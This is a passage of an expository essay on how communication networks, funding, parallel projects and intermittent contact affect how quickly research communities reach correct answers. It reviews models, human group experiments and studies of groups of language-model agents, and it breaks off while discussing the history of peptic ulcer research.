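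Finally, the dense networks are fast only because researchers can see one another's results. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, consider people who see their neighbors' choices but not their evidence. Everyone receives new private evidence in every round regardless of what they choose, so they have no reason to free-ride on others' experiments, yet learning is still slow. When a person's own evidence points the right way 90 percent of the time, no community learns more than ten times as fast as an individual in the long run, regardless of its size, its network or how patient its members are. In the long run, a thousand people who see only one another's choices learn no faster than ten who share their evidence. If people learned any faster, they would trust the choices around them more than their own evidence, and their own choices would stop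 revealing anything new. Additional links may therefore save little time if researchers announce which approach they favor but don't share their data.

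## Keeping variety without cutting communication

In Zollman's model, missing links protect a community by keeping some researchers working on a theory after unlucky results. A community could instead share every result and make sure that some researchers keep working on the theory. It might then become more reliable without the long delays of a sparse network.

### When evidence arrives whatever people believe

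*A Communication-Efficient Algorithm for Exponentially Fast Non-Bayesian Learning in Networks* (Mitra, Richards and Sundaram, 2019) works out how infrequent communication affects learning when evidence doesn't depend on beliefs. Every member of a network receives a private observation at each step and tries to identify which of several hypotheses is true. Some members' observations can't distinguish certain hypotheses, so those members need help from others.

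The members exchange beliefs at intervals that grow by a factor a. They communicate at every step if a is 1, and at steps 1, 4, 13, 40 and 121 if a is 3. At each exchange, a member looks at their neighbors' probabilities and the one supported by their own observations, takes the lowest for each hypothesis, and rescales the results to add up to one. One well-informed neighbor is therefore enough to rule out a hypothesis, and hearing the same opinion again doesn't change the result.

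Mitra and colleagues proved that everyone eventually becomes certain of the truth, however large a is. But suppose that only one member's observations can rule out a particular false hypothesis, and that this member's confidence in it would shrink at rate K. For a member d links away, the theorem guarantees a rate of only K/aᵈ⁺¹. If members communicated at every step, the guaranteed rate would be K for everyone, whatever the network's shape. If a is 3, the guaranteed rate for a member two links away is K/27, so that member may need 27 times as long to become equally confident. The actual rate could be higher, but it was very close to the guaranteed rate in a simulation with seven members.

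Communicating less often slows learning here and doesn't make the final answer more reliable. So sparse networks help in Zollman's simulations because they affect what researchers choose to test, and a community can change those choices directly.

### Guaranteeing some trials

The four medical researchers lose the better treatment 44 percent of the time if they share everything, and 30 percent if they share nothing. A funder could instead pay for a fixed number of trials of the new treatment, whatever the early results show, with everyone seeing every result. After these trials, the researchers would again follow their own beliefs. They would lose the better treatment only if unfavorable trials outnumbered favorable ones by two at that point or later.

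| Guaranteed trials | Chance of losing the better treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 50 | 10% |

Twenty guaranteed trials protect the new treatment better than isolation does, and A and B can switch as soon as they find the results convincing. If the new treatment is worse, curing 40 instead of 50 percent of patients, using it in twenty trials leads to two fewer cures on average. The guarantee works much like the strong initial opinions in Zollman's 2010 simulations, except that it ends after a known number of trials.

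Medical ethics may rule it out, though. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) cites the principle of equipoise, under which doctors may enroll patients in a trial only if the doctors are uncertain which treatment is better. After two bad results, all four researchers favor the old treatment. Wu and O'Connor suggest that where researchers still disagree, funders can pay each one to test the treatment they prefer.

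### Credit for unpopular work

Competition for credit may also lead researchers to spread out without anyone assigning them. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that a community may do best when some members work on the less promising theory, because one more person adds little to a crowded project. Scientists who want credit have a reason to join the smaller group, while those who only want to work on the most likely theory do not.

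For example, suppose that ten researchers must choose between an established theory and a rival, and that at most one can succeed. With n researchers, the established theory succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ), and the rival with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ). If everyone chooses the established theory, which is more likely to succeed, the community succeeds 58 percent of the time. With the best division, six on the established theory and four on the rival, it succeeds 76 percent of the time.

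Now suppose those working on the successful theory share the credit equally. If all ten members of a group work on the established theory, each can expect 5.8 percent of the prize, but someone who works on the rival alone can expect 9 percent. People therefore move to the rival until eight work on the established theory and two on the rival, when nobody gains by moving. The community then succeeds 72 percent of the time, so selfish researchers achieve most of the possible improvement while sharing all their results.

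Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, similarly argued that the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first is especially good at dividing resources efficiently among research programs.

But real researchers, unlike those in the example, may not know how many people are working on each theory or how likely each theory is to succeed. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of a University of Pennsylvania research project, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon got qualitatively different results when they slightly weakened two key assumptions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models.

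Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* that rewarding only the first discoverer also discourages people from repeating experiments. This is a serious drawback for a community that might abandon a good treatment after two unlucky trials, because someone needs to run a third.

### Publishing only stronger results

Another proposal is to keep the links but be more selective about what researchers share through them. Angere and Olsson (2017), in *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, simulated groups of 25 researchers investigating whether a claim was true, which it always was. Researchers occasionally got results from their own work. They also told their neighbors whether they believed the claim, but not why. They trusted any source, including their own work, less if it contradicted what they believed.

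With no restrictions on what people said, more links made the groups less accurate, even though members received evidence regardless of their beliefs. After 25 steps, researchers who never communicated had gained about five times as much confidence in the truth as those in complete networks. Repetition caused this. If most members initially leaned slightly towards the wrong view, they kept hearing it from one another, and some came to treat their own results as evidence for the opposite conclusion. This can't happen under Mitra and colleagues' rule, because repeating an opinion has no additional effect.

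Angere and Olsson then allowed researchers to state a view only if they were nearly certain of it and had a new supporting result of their own. Under these rules, extra links never reduced the group's average confidence in the truth. When the required certainty was 95 percent, denser networks reached a higher final level of confidence, and reached it sooner. The rules helped much less when groups decided by majority vote. Majorities were still usually most accurate with little or no communication.

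Near-certainty may also take longer than a deadline allows. In the main simulations, a researcher's results were right 55 percent of the time on average. A researcher who knew this and relied only on their own work would need 23 more supporting results than opposing ones to go from 50 to 99 percent confidence, and there were only 25 steps. The simulated researchers could often reach 99 percent sooner because they tended to trust their results too much.

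The rule, in effect, also deliberately cuts communication, though it lets strong results through. In the medical example, neither C nor D would publish their single unlucky trial, so the new treatment would survive for the same reason as if they had no link. Sharing weak results but labeling them as weak wouldn't help in Zollman's model, because his researchers already give every result the correct weight.

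### What each method costs

Wu and O'Connor compare seven ways of keeping variety that have appeared in models of science. The table summarizes their assessment and combines stubbornness and confirmation bias in one row.

| Source of variety | Main drawbacks | Wu and O'Connor's view |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer links | Slows learning, often for little benefit; may divide the community permanently | Usually not worth it, except as a temporary check on results |
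| Stubbornness or mild confirmation bias | Stronger forms divide the community; stubborn scientists may damage public trust | Too risky to encourage |
| Distrust between social groups | Too much prevents agreement | Recruit a wider range of people, but don't encourage distrust |
| Companies that keep results private | Only the companies benefit | Require them to share, perhaps after a delay |
| Ignoring marginalized researchers | Unjust, and those who ignore them learn less | Give these researchers' work more attention |
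| Funding for less promising work | Needs coordination; researchers risk getting no credit | Promising |

In the models of secretive companies and ignored researchers, one group sees everyone's results, while the rest see fewer and so keep testing a wider range of theories. The well-informed group learns from this variety, but the others may settle on the worse theory. March's fast learners similarly gained most from the slow learners around them.

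Funding unpopular work keeps variety while letting everybody see the results. It also comes closest to what decision theory recommends for an individual facing a bandit problem, which is to choose the best-looking option most of the time and occasionally try the others. A community can do this by having a few laboratories always work on the less promising options. But variety of method may not be enough if groups give up too easily. In the simulations in *Tolerance to failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity*, mixing learning strategies helped only when groups tolerated failure.

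### Trying several approaches at once

A deadline gives a community another reason to divide up its approaches, because there may be no time to try them in turn. Economists studied this problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. According to RAND's summary of the paper, a developer in a hurry should run more projects in parallel and spend faster on each one.

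Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example from Nelson (1961). The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million, and has a 40 percent chance of showing that its design is good. A good design takes another 20 months and $50 million to complete, while any other takes another 50 months and $100 million. The Air Force completes only one design, and chooses a good one if it has found one.

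| Strategy | Average cost | Average time | Chance of finishing in 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | 40% |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months | 64% |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months | 78% |
| Up to three in turn | $80 million | 66 months | 40% |

Trying designs in turn is cheapest because the Air Force stops building prototypes once it finds a good design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three prototypes at once is best. With a fixed deadline of 40 months, trying designs in turn is no better than building a single prototype, because the Air Force has to find a good design in the first 20 months. Building three prototypes at once almost doubles the chance of success and costs about 13 percent more than trying them in turn.

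Scherer also considered attempts that each take a year and have a 1 percent chance of success. Spreading them over two years was much more profitable than making them all in one year, because an early success made the rest unnecessary. Spreading them over three or four years added little. A community with time for two rounds of attempts can therefore get most of the savings from working in sequence. Working in sequence becomes more attractive if each attempt teaches people how to improve the next, while working in parallel becomes more attractive if teams can learn from one another as they go, which requires them to communicate.

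### Shared weaknesses and small teams

The benefit of parallel work depends on how independent the approaches are. Suppose each approach has a 20 percent chance of succeeding by the deadline, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n approaches succeeds is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.2 for one approach, 0.59 for four and 0.83 for eight. With enough time, a single team could try all eight in turn and also reach 0.83. But if there is time for only one attempt each, eight teams are over four times as likely to succeed as one.

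Now suppose that all the approaches rely on the same assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is false, they all fail, and if it is true, each has a 40 percent chance of succeeding. A single approach still has a 20 percent chance overall, but eight together have only a 49 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and adding more cannot raise that above 50 percent. Scherer warns that approaches may share an assumption in this way when a single organization runs all the projects and favors certain broad technical ideas.

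A shortage of people also limits the benefit of variety. Suppose a community has enough researchers for four full teams, each with a 20 percent chance of success, and a half-sized team has a 5 percent chance. Splitting the same people into eight half-sized teams, each trying a different approach, then lowers the chance that at least one team succeeds from 59 to 34 percent. Splitting them would raise that chance only if half-sized teams succeeded more than about 10.6 percent of the time.

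| | One approach | Four approaches | Eight approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, full teams | 20% | 59% | 83% |
| Shared assumption, full teams | 20% | 44% | 49% |
| Independent, people for only four full teams | 20% | 59% | 34% |
| Shared assumption, people for only four full teams | 20% | 44% | 28% |

Isolation doesn't guarantee variety either. If eight groups each choose one of the eight independent approaches at random without consulting the others, they will cover about five on average, and their chance of success will be 68 percent, compared with 83 percent if they covered all eight. If they all choose the most fashionable approach, the chance is 20 percent. Groups need to know one another's plans to avoid duplicating approaches, even if they keep their results to themselves.

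### How often groups need to compare results

Computer scientists have calculated how much time a group loses by communicating only occasionally. In their models, several machines look for the best of many options, each trying one option per step, and at certain times they all share what they have learned. They follow a plan made in advance, so a machine doesn't drop an option just because it looks slightly worse at the moment. The speed-up is how many times faster the group finds the best option than one machine alone.

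Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013) showed in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* that k machines that communicate only once, at the end, can work about √k times faster than one machine, and that no method limited to one exchange does better in general. A simple majority vote gives no speed-up, because each machine would need enough evidence to have a reasonable chance of being right by itself. Their method saves time by giving each machine a random selection of the options at the start. Each machine spends half its time finding the best of its options and the other half testing that one further. The group then picks the option with the best average result among those that enough machines have chosen.

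Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, extended this to several exchanges when the total time is fixed in advance. If K machines work in R periods, with an exchange between consecutive periods, their speed-up is about K⁽ᴿ⁻¹⁾ᐟᴿ. The table applies this formula to 64 researchers working on a problem that would take one person 640 steps.

| Exchanges | Approximate speed-up | Steps needed |
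|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 640 |
| 1 | 8 | 80 |
| 2 | 16 | 40 |
| 3 | 23 | 28 |
| 5 | 32 | 20 |
| After every step | 64 | 10 |

The first exchange saves 560 steps, while going from five exchanges to constant communication saves only ten. Groups could therefore meet a deadline of 100 steps by working separately and comparing results once, but they would miss it if they never compared results. With only 15 steps, they would need to communicate much more often. These figures leave out logarithmic factors, which could make a considerable difference in a group of this size.

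Tao and colleagues also found that when the best options are almost equally good, machines that know how much time they have need fewer exchanges than machines that must reach a set level of confidence. Some people in laboratory experiments do better when they communicate only from time to time, but in these models, the only reason to wait between exchanges is that communication takes resources.

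### Who decides what to protect

Someone has to decide which approaches to protect, and funders may not know which to choose. Wu and O'Connor point out that scientists often disagree about what the evidence shows and which theories it supports. Expert opinion can also change quickly. Scherer notes that in the early atomic bomb program, the five methods of producing bomb material changed rank several times between 1940 and 1943. Experts considered centrifuges one of the best options in December 1941, but officials canceled the centrifuge plant less than a year later.

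A funder can support several approaches without knowing which is best. Wu and O'Connor suggest rejecting clearly inadequate proposals and holding a lottery among most of the others, perhaps with better odds for the favorites. In the example with eight approaches, even random choices raised the chance of success from 20 to 68 percent. But a lottery doesn't reveal whether the proposals share a weakness, and it can't include ideas that nobody has proposed.

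Funders also need influence over what researchers do. Researchers usually choose their own topics, and in many fields the money comes from several sources. Wu and O'Connor note that businesses fund 72 percent of research and development in the United States. Those businesses may have little interest in a public body's plan. A field with one or two large funders is much easier to coordinate.

Moving people also takes time. Viola (2015), in *Some remark on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that switching a scientist from one method to another always takes resources, so a community has to plan its recruitment and training. Close to a deadline, it may be too late to build a new team, so the only practical option may be to protect an existing one that works on an unpopular approach. Wu and O'Connor recommend long-term grants for such laboratories and extra compensation for their members,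 because they are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it.

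## Experiments with groups of people and of AI agents

The models so far all fix in advance how researchers respond to one another's results. Real people may copy more or less than simulated researchers do, or stop exploring because they expect someone else to do it. Psychologists and sociologists have therefore put people into small artificial networks and given them puzzles. A computer shows each player their neighbors' latest solutions and scores, and the player then chooses what to try next.

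Most of these puzzles involve searching among many possible solutions, and the scores are exact. A group can get stuck on a local peak, but it can't abandon a good solution because of an unlucky trial, as the four medical researchers did. The experiments therefore test Zollman's simulation much less directly than Lazer and Friedman's, in which well-connected groups led early but poorly connected ones finished ahead.

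### Two early experiments that disagree

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers. A hidden rule scored each guess, and players could see their neighbors' guesses and scores. Networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed little exploration, while networks made up of local cliques did better on problems that rewarded a broad search. Jonard and colleagues see this as some support for the idea that less communication can help, but they call the experimental evidence as a whole mixed.

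Much of the doubt comes from Mason and Watts (2012), who ran 256 web experiments for *Collaborative learning in networks*. Groups of 16 people had 15 rounds to search a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding position. Every player had three neighbors in every network, so the networks differed only in how many steps separated the players. The faster networks did better, even though the map had many local peaks, which should have favored the slower ones.

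The players in this experiment differed from Lazer and Friedman's simulated problem solvers, who always copy a better solution if they can see one. Mason and Watts found that people's decisions to explore or copy depended on the network around them, strategic considerations and how much the peaks differed in value. The game also lasted only 15 rounds, which may not have been enough time for the slower networks to overtake the faster ones as they do in the simulations.

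### Two lines of work that had to meet

A longer game gave the opposite result. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, asked 144 students in Montpellier to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Players started with six ingredients and combined three at a time, which allowed 56 combinations. The two best combinations each unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. A1 led to A2 and A3, and B1 to B2 and B3. Players needed both A3 and B3 to get further. But each new ingredient earned higher scores than the last, so a player who already had A2 would lose points by switching to the B ingredients.

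The students played in groups of six. In twelve of the groups, all six players saw one another's remedies after every trial. Each of the other twelve groups was split into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's remedies for the first 36 of the 72 trials. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three trials and then returned to their own pair for three, until everyone had made one visit. Players had 25 seconds for each trial and five seconds to look at the results, so the game took about 36 minutes.

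| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 50% | 92% |
| Found B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Found both | 0% | 58% |

Seven of the twelve partly connected groups found both ingredients, and all seven then combined them. If the arrangement made no difference, all seven successes would fall under the same arrangement about 1 time in 220.

The fully connected groups were ahead in the first half of the game. In almost 70 percent of cases, their players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. But these groups reached their best remedy after only 35 trials on average and never developed an alternative. If the game had stopped at trial 30, the fully connected groups would have done better.

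In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to follow the same line, so they had nothing to combine. If each pair chose a line by tossing a coin, this would happen a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of twelve. Assigning one pair to A and another to B would have prevented these three failures without isolating anyone for longer.

In the other two groups, the pairs started on different lines, but during the visits the less successful players saw a more rewarding remedy and switched to it before their own line had produced its third ingredient. Derex and Boyd point out that separation preserves variety only if ideas spread between groups more slowly than the groups produce them. Reconnecting groups too early therefore loses the benefit of separating them, while waiting too long may leave no time to combine what they found.

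Derex and Boyd designed the puzzle so that progress depended on combining two lines of work, which many real problems may not require. They also note that learning a colleague's recipe took no effort in the game, whereas small isolated groups in real life can lose skills. A later simulation study, *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, revisited experiments of this type and found that the best network under some conditions could be the worst under others, and that chance affected the outcome as much as the network did.

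### Data scientists who could only improve

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) used a task closer to research. They asked 180 people with training in statistics to choose the variables for a statistical model that would predict an outcome from a data set. In one problem, the outcome was a large company's weekly sales. Participants could include or leave out each of 14 variables, which gave 16,384 possible models.

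In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem for 15 rounds from the same starting solutions. One group was a complete network, in which everyone saw a leaderboard of the four best solutions. The other was a ring, in which players saw the solutions of the two people on each side of them, so they also had four to look at. Seven trials used groups of ten and one used groups of twenty.

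The rules made people behave much like Lazer and Friedman's problem solvers. Players could explore only by adding or removing a variable, and if the result was worse, the computer restored their earlier model. They could copy a neighbor only if that neighbor had a better solution.

After the first round, the average solution was 69 percent better in the complete networks than in the rings, because 64 percent of people in the complete networks had immediately copied the best solution available. But by the end, the rings had both a better average solution and a better best solution in all eight trials. If the network made no difference, all eight trials would favor the same network less than 1 percent of the time. The rings' best solutions were 20 percent better on average. Rings found the best possible solution in four trials, and complete networks never did.

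People in the rings and the complete networks explored equally often, but the rings tried 36 percent more distinct solutions because their members were making small changes to many different models, while most members of the complete networks were making small changes to the same few.

The rings quickly overtook the complete networks. By round 8, an average of 58 percent of ring members had a better solution than anyone in the matching complete network, and by the end 84 percent did. The rings probably overtook so soon because they were not very sparse. A ring of ten with four neighbors each has 20 of the 45 possible links, and a solution can reach everyone in three rounds.

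### Copying or the clock

Mason and Watts's result could be due to how people copied or to the length of the game. If the game was too short, the faster networks' lead should shrink as play goes on, and the slower networks should win a game of, say, 60 rounds. If copying was the reason, extra rounds would not help the slower networks, but making players follow the simulated rule would, even in 15 rounds. The cleanest test would use the same map for short and long games, and run each length both with free copying and with the simulated rule.

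Brackbill and Centola's experiment resembles the short game with the simulated rule, and the slower networks did better in it. So 15 rounds can be enough for slower networks to do better when people copy as the models assume. This is evidence that copying mattered in the earlier experiment, but it isn't conclusive because the two experiments differed in other ways.

| | Mason and Watts | Derex and Boyd | Brackbill and Centola |
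|---|---|---|---|
| People per group | 16 | 6 | 10, or 20 in one trial |
| Rounds | 15 | 72 | 15 |
| Could players move to a worse solution? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could players explore anywhere in one move? | Yes | No | No |
| Better at the end | Faster networks | Partly connected groups | Slower networks |

One difference is how slow the slower networks were. In Brackbill and Centola's rings of ten, the average distance between two people was 1.7 steps. In Mason and Watts's groups of 16, where everyone had three neighbors, it couldn't be less than 2.2. Brackbill and Centola's slow networks therefore had shorter paths than Mason and Watts's fastest ones, so solutions had more time to spread within 15 rounds. The length of the game could still explain part of the disagreement.

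Derex and Boyd propose another explanation, based on the landscape. On Mason and Watts's map, any player could try any position at any time, so a group on a low peak could escape with one lucky choice. In the remedy game, players could not use A3 until they had discovered everything that led to it. Being stuck is much more serious when the alternative takes many steps to reach and scores poorly until the last one. A research field whose rival approaches each need years of preparatory work would resemble the remedy game more than the map.

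The best network may also depend on what people can do with their contacts. In all these experiments, players could see solutions and scores but could not explain anything to one another. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulates people with different skills who can also work together to find improvements that neither could have found alone. Inefficient networks produced better solutions when people mostly copied, and highly connected ones did when people mostly collaborated. The simulation compared two extremes, a fully connected group and a line of people linked only to those next to them. Highly connected groups could benefit from both activities by collaborating first and copying later. Experiments that allow only copying therefore leave out collaboration, which is one of the main reasons researchers stay in touch.

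The experiments also allow a rough estimate of how much time a community needs for limited contact to be worthwhile. Under the condition given earlier for a random end, the expected time left has to exceed c/ln 2, or about 1.44c, if the lead changes in round c and the two networks' leads are equally large. If the lead changed at round 5 in the data science problems, the expected time would have to exceed about seven rounds. If it changed at trial 40 in the remedy game, the expected time would have to exceed about 58 trials, and the game lasted only 72. The lead changed that late mostly because the experimenters kept the pairs apart for 36 trials, so a shorter separation might have been enough.

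These delays are far shorter than those in the two-theory simulations, but players in these games learn the exact value of a solution within seconds and never have to repeat a noisy experiment.

### Seeing each other's work at intervals

Brackbill and Centola suggest that organizations could reward people for holding diverse solutions, even inferior ones. Where that is impossible, they recommend smaller working groups and less frequent meetings. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) tested the frequency of contact directly in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*.

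The players had to find the shortest route that visits 25 cities on a map and returns to the start, a standard problem with many local peaks. They worked in groups of three and had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds for each map. In some groups, players saw their groupmates' latest routes in every round after the first. In others, they saw them only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and in the rest they never did.

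| | Constant contact | Every third round | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Rounds in which a player was close to the shortest route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Chance of improving from there | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

Without contact, many players were left with poor routes. Constant contact improved the average route but made groups less likely to find the shortest one. With intermittent contact, the average route was about as good as under constant contact, and groups found the shortest route at least as often as those with no contact.

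The last two rows of the table help to explain why. Players in constant contact often got close but then stopped improving, while isolated players kept improving but seldom got close. A player counted as close when 22 or 23 of the 25 legs were right and nobody in the group had yet found the shortest route. Multiplying the two rows gives the share of rounds in which someone improved a route that was already nearly right, which is 0.5 percent under constant contact, 0.6 percent with no contact and 0.9 percent with intermittent contact.

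Even the leader, the player with the best route in the group, improved most in the rounds when contact resumed. The leader had no better route to copy, but the others had been working separately, and their routes, though longer overall, contained correct legs that the leader had missed. Under constant contact, the others' routes were too similar to the leader's to help much.

The computer science models in the previous section don't include this benefit. Groups with intermittent contact saw one another's work in five rounds instead of sixteen, and Bernstein and colleagues found that their average route across the whole game was no worse. For a community with a deadline, intermittent contact is more attractive than removing links permanently. The community would still need at least one exchange before the deadline, because until round 4 these groups were no different from groups with no contact.

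The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. After Bernstein and colleagues adjusted for the map and the players' ability, the odds of finding the shortest route under constant contact were about 41 percent of the odds under intermittent contact, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 18 to 92 percent. The true difference could therefore be very large or quite small. The difference between intermittent contact and no contact could easily be due to chance.

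The benefit also disappeared in a further set of trials, in which the computer displayed each player's best route so far and let them reload it with one click. Groups then tried between 20 and 29 percent fewer different routes, and groups in all three arrangements found the shortest route in 38 or 39 percent of trials. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that people's own past successes can hold back their exploration in the same way as other people's successes do. Researchers always have their own best results available, and a laboratory that spends three months alone refining its last paper will have little new to bring to a meeting.

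The groups had only three members, and each map took at most about 14 minutes. People who spend years on an approach have careers and reputations tied to it, which may make them slower to abandon it or learn from someone else's. In all these experiments, the designers knew the best solution, or at least how to score every attempt. Researchers who can't agree on which result is better would find it harder to benefit from even a well-timed exchange.

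### Groups of AI agents

With AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can carry out a task over many steps, researchers can run such groups more cheaply and for longer. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that we should expect deep intellectual breakthroughs from diverse groups of agents, not from a single superintelligent one. They say such groups search more widely, take longer to settle on a misleading answer, and can leave careful work to some members and speculation to others. They think this follows from the structure of difficult problems and doesn't depend on anything specifically human. They also think AI agents lose less than people do by working in groups.

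Their evidence comes from episodes in the history of science and from models of human groups, including those by Zollman and by Lazer and Friedman. Whether it carries over to AI agents depends on whether the agents in a group are really diverse and change their minds when they should. Two recent experiments bear on these conditions.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied what happens when models learn from text that models have written. Errors can then build up from one generation to the next until only a narrow and inaccurate set of ideas is left. Hodel and West wanted to know whether several different models would resist this better than one. They compared communities of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models, all starting as identical copies. A round went as follows:

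1. Each model trained on an equal share of the available text, with no overlap between the shares.
2. Each model wrote new text of the same length as its share.
3. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled everything the models had written, then dealt it out equally as the training text for the next round.

Every community had the same total amount of text, so each model in the community of 16 had a sixteenth as much to learn from as a single model. Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted passages from real Wikipedia articles, and repeated the process for ten rounds with two families of models.

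The single model did best at the start, when the training text was still the original, but its predictions then deteriorated quickly. The 16 models started out much worse and improved over time. When Hodel and West averaged performance over all rounds up to a given point, the single model was best only for periods of fewer than four rounds in one family and fewer than three in the other. Over ten rounds, four models were best. The best number of models kept rising when they extended the experiment to 20 rounds.

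So the best degree of division depended on the time available, as it did in the simulations of human researchers, and also on how success was measured. An average over all rounds includes the single model's early lead, which it held only before any retraining on generated text. Someone who cared only about performance at a known final round would therefore have had reason to divide the text even with fewer rounds available.

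Larger models and more text made the single model's collapse worse and increased the benefit of division. The benefit persisted when a tenth of the training text in each round was original. But the models predicted text and did no research, and even the larger ones had only 350 million parameters, far fewer than current systems have. The models also did not keep their work private, since each received a random share of what all the others had written. The experiment supports giving groups different material to learn from, which is closer to dividing up approaches than to cutting links.

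### When agents disagree without changing their minds

In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) tested whether temporary disagreement helps a group of agents recover from a mistake. Each group had five copies of the same model. The agents first discussed a false claim, such as that eating only lemons can cure all forms of cancer, as though everyone accepted it. At the fourth of up to ten turns, they received an authoritative correction, and Arman recorded whether the group then rejected the claim.

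In some groups, a program monitored how similar the agents' replies were by converting each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measuring how far the five lists lay from their average. When the replies became too similar, the program told each agent to find a different flaw or blind spot in the group's view, or a counterexample to it. This is an artificial form of transient diversity, since the agents had to disagree only when they were converging. In other groups, the agents kept contrasting personas throughout.

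Arman ran 310 conversations under each condition with each of two models, ten for each of 31 false claims. With OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, temporary dissent raised the recovery rate by 17.7 percentage points compared with ordinary discussion, while fixed personas lowered it by 8.1 points. The theory of transient diversity would predict this, since only the dissent was temporary.

Temporary dissent made no difference with Google's gemini-2.5-flash. About 26 or 27 percent of groups recovered with or without it, even though the instruction to dissent made the replies more varied. Arman examined a sample of 160 replies to find out why. After the instruction, 94 percent of the Gemini replies kept the false claim and offered a new explanation for it, compared with 24 percent of the gpt-4o-mini replies. For instance, agents discussing the lemon diet could satisfy the instruction by disputing which substance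 in lemons supposedly cures cancer.

Both groups would have seemed diverse to someone who looked only at how varied the replies were. Arman therefore recommends measuring how often an intervention makes agents give up a false premise, as well as how much their wording differs.

Both models were small and well behind the best systems by the time the paper appeared, and more capable ones might handle such claims better. The 310 conversations covered only 31 claims, so they provide less evidence than 310 independent conversations would. gpt-4o-mini also judged whether each group had recovered, and it might have favored replies in its own style. The agents had no experiments to run, and all five could follow the whole discussion, so the study tests a way of producing dissent but doesn't show what would happen if some of the links between agents were missing.

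### Errors that copies share

Using copies of one model changes the effects that missing links can have. In the medical example, researcher C abandons the new treatment as soon as unfavorable trials outnumber favorable ones. Suppose the new treatment is better and a community consists of four copies of C, each running one trial per round.

If the copies share everything, they lose the better treatment 38 percent of the time. If they share nothing, each gives up on it with probability 67 percent, but they all give up only 20 percent of the time because their trials are independent. Isolation therefore protects a group of copies from bad luck, just as it protects a group of different people.

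Suppose the community consists of four copies of A, who gives the new treatment only a 33 percent chance. None of them will ever test it, with or without links between them. The community has no members like C and D, and cutting links doesn't add any.

An agent's errors can therefore come from its particular data or from a bias that all the copies have, and only the errors from data differ between copies. Statisticians describe the mixture with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the agents' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of n agents' estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

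n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ is 0.5, five agents are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under two. However many copies join in, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ. Keeping the agents apart can prevent ρ from rising further as they influence one another, but it can't reduce the part that was there before they exchanged a word.

Arman's results suggest that the shared part can include how agents interpret evidence. The Gemini agents all received the correction, but in most of the sampled replies they fitted it into the same false belief, using different words. If such agents worked on separate projects and compared conclusions at the end, their agreement might look like independent confirmation even though they had all made the same mistake.

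To reduce errors of this kind, a community would need agents that differ before they start work. It could use models from different developers, train them on different material as Hodel and West did, or include people who reason differently. Giving agents different instructions is easier, but the fixed personas in Arman's experiment made recovery less likely. An experiment that compared copies of one model with a mixture of models, each in sparse and dense networks, would show how much of the benefit of isolation remains when the agents share their biases. It would need problems on which the agents start out wrong, since isolation would do little to help copies that start out right.

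## Research communities that worked against the clock

Players in the experiments finished their puzzles in minutes, while real fields spend years on questions whose answers nobody knows in advance. The history of these fields can show which of the models' mechanisms also operate in practice, and roughly how much delay they cause. But nobody can rerun that history with fewer links between researchers, so there is no controlled comparison. People also tend to choose cases because of how they ended. Philosophers discuss rejected theories that turned out to be right far more often than the many that a field quickly and correctly dropped, and successful crash programs are better known than failed ones.

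### Peptic ulcers

Zollman's main example of a community that shared too much is the researchers who studied peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In 1875 two bacteriologists proposed that bacteria caused the ulcers, and at about the same time other researchers began to blame stomach acid. In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer describe the usual account, in which researchers pursued both hypotheses until 1954 without decisively confirming or refuting either.

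In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria living there. He concluded that contamination explained earlier sightings. The stain he used shows these bacteria poorly, and a silver stain would have worked much better. On the usual account, his study persuaded almost everyone to give up on bacteria and concentrate on reducing acid.

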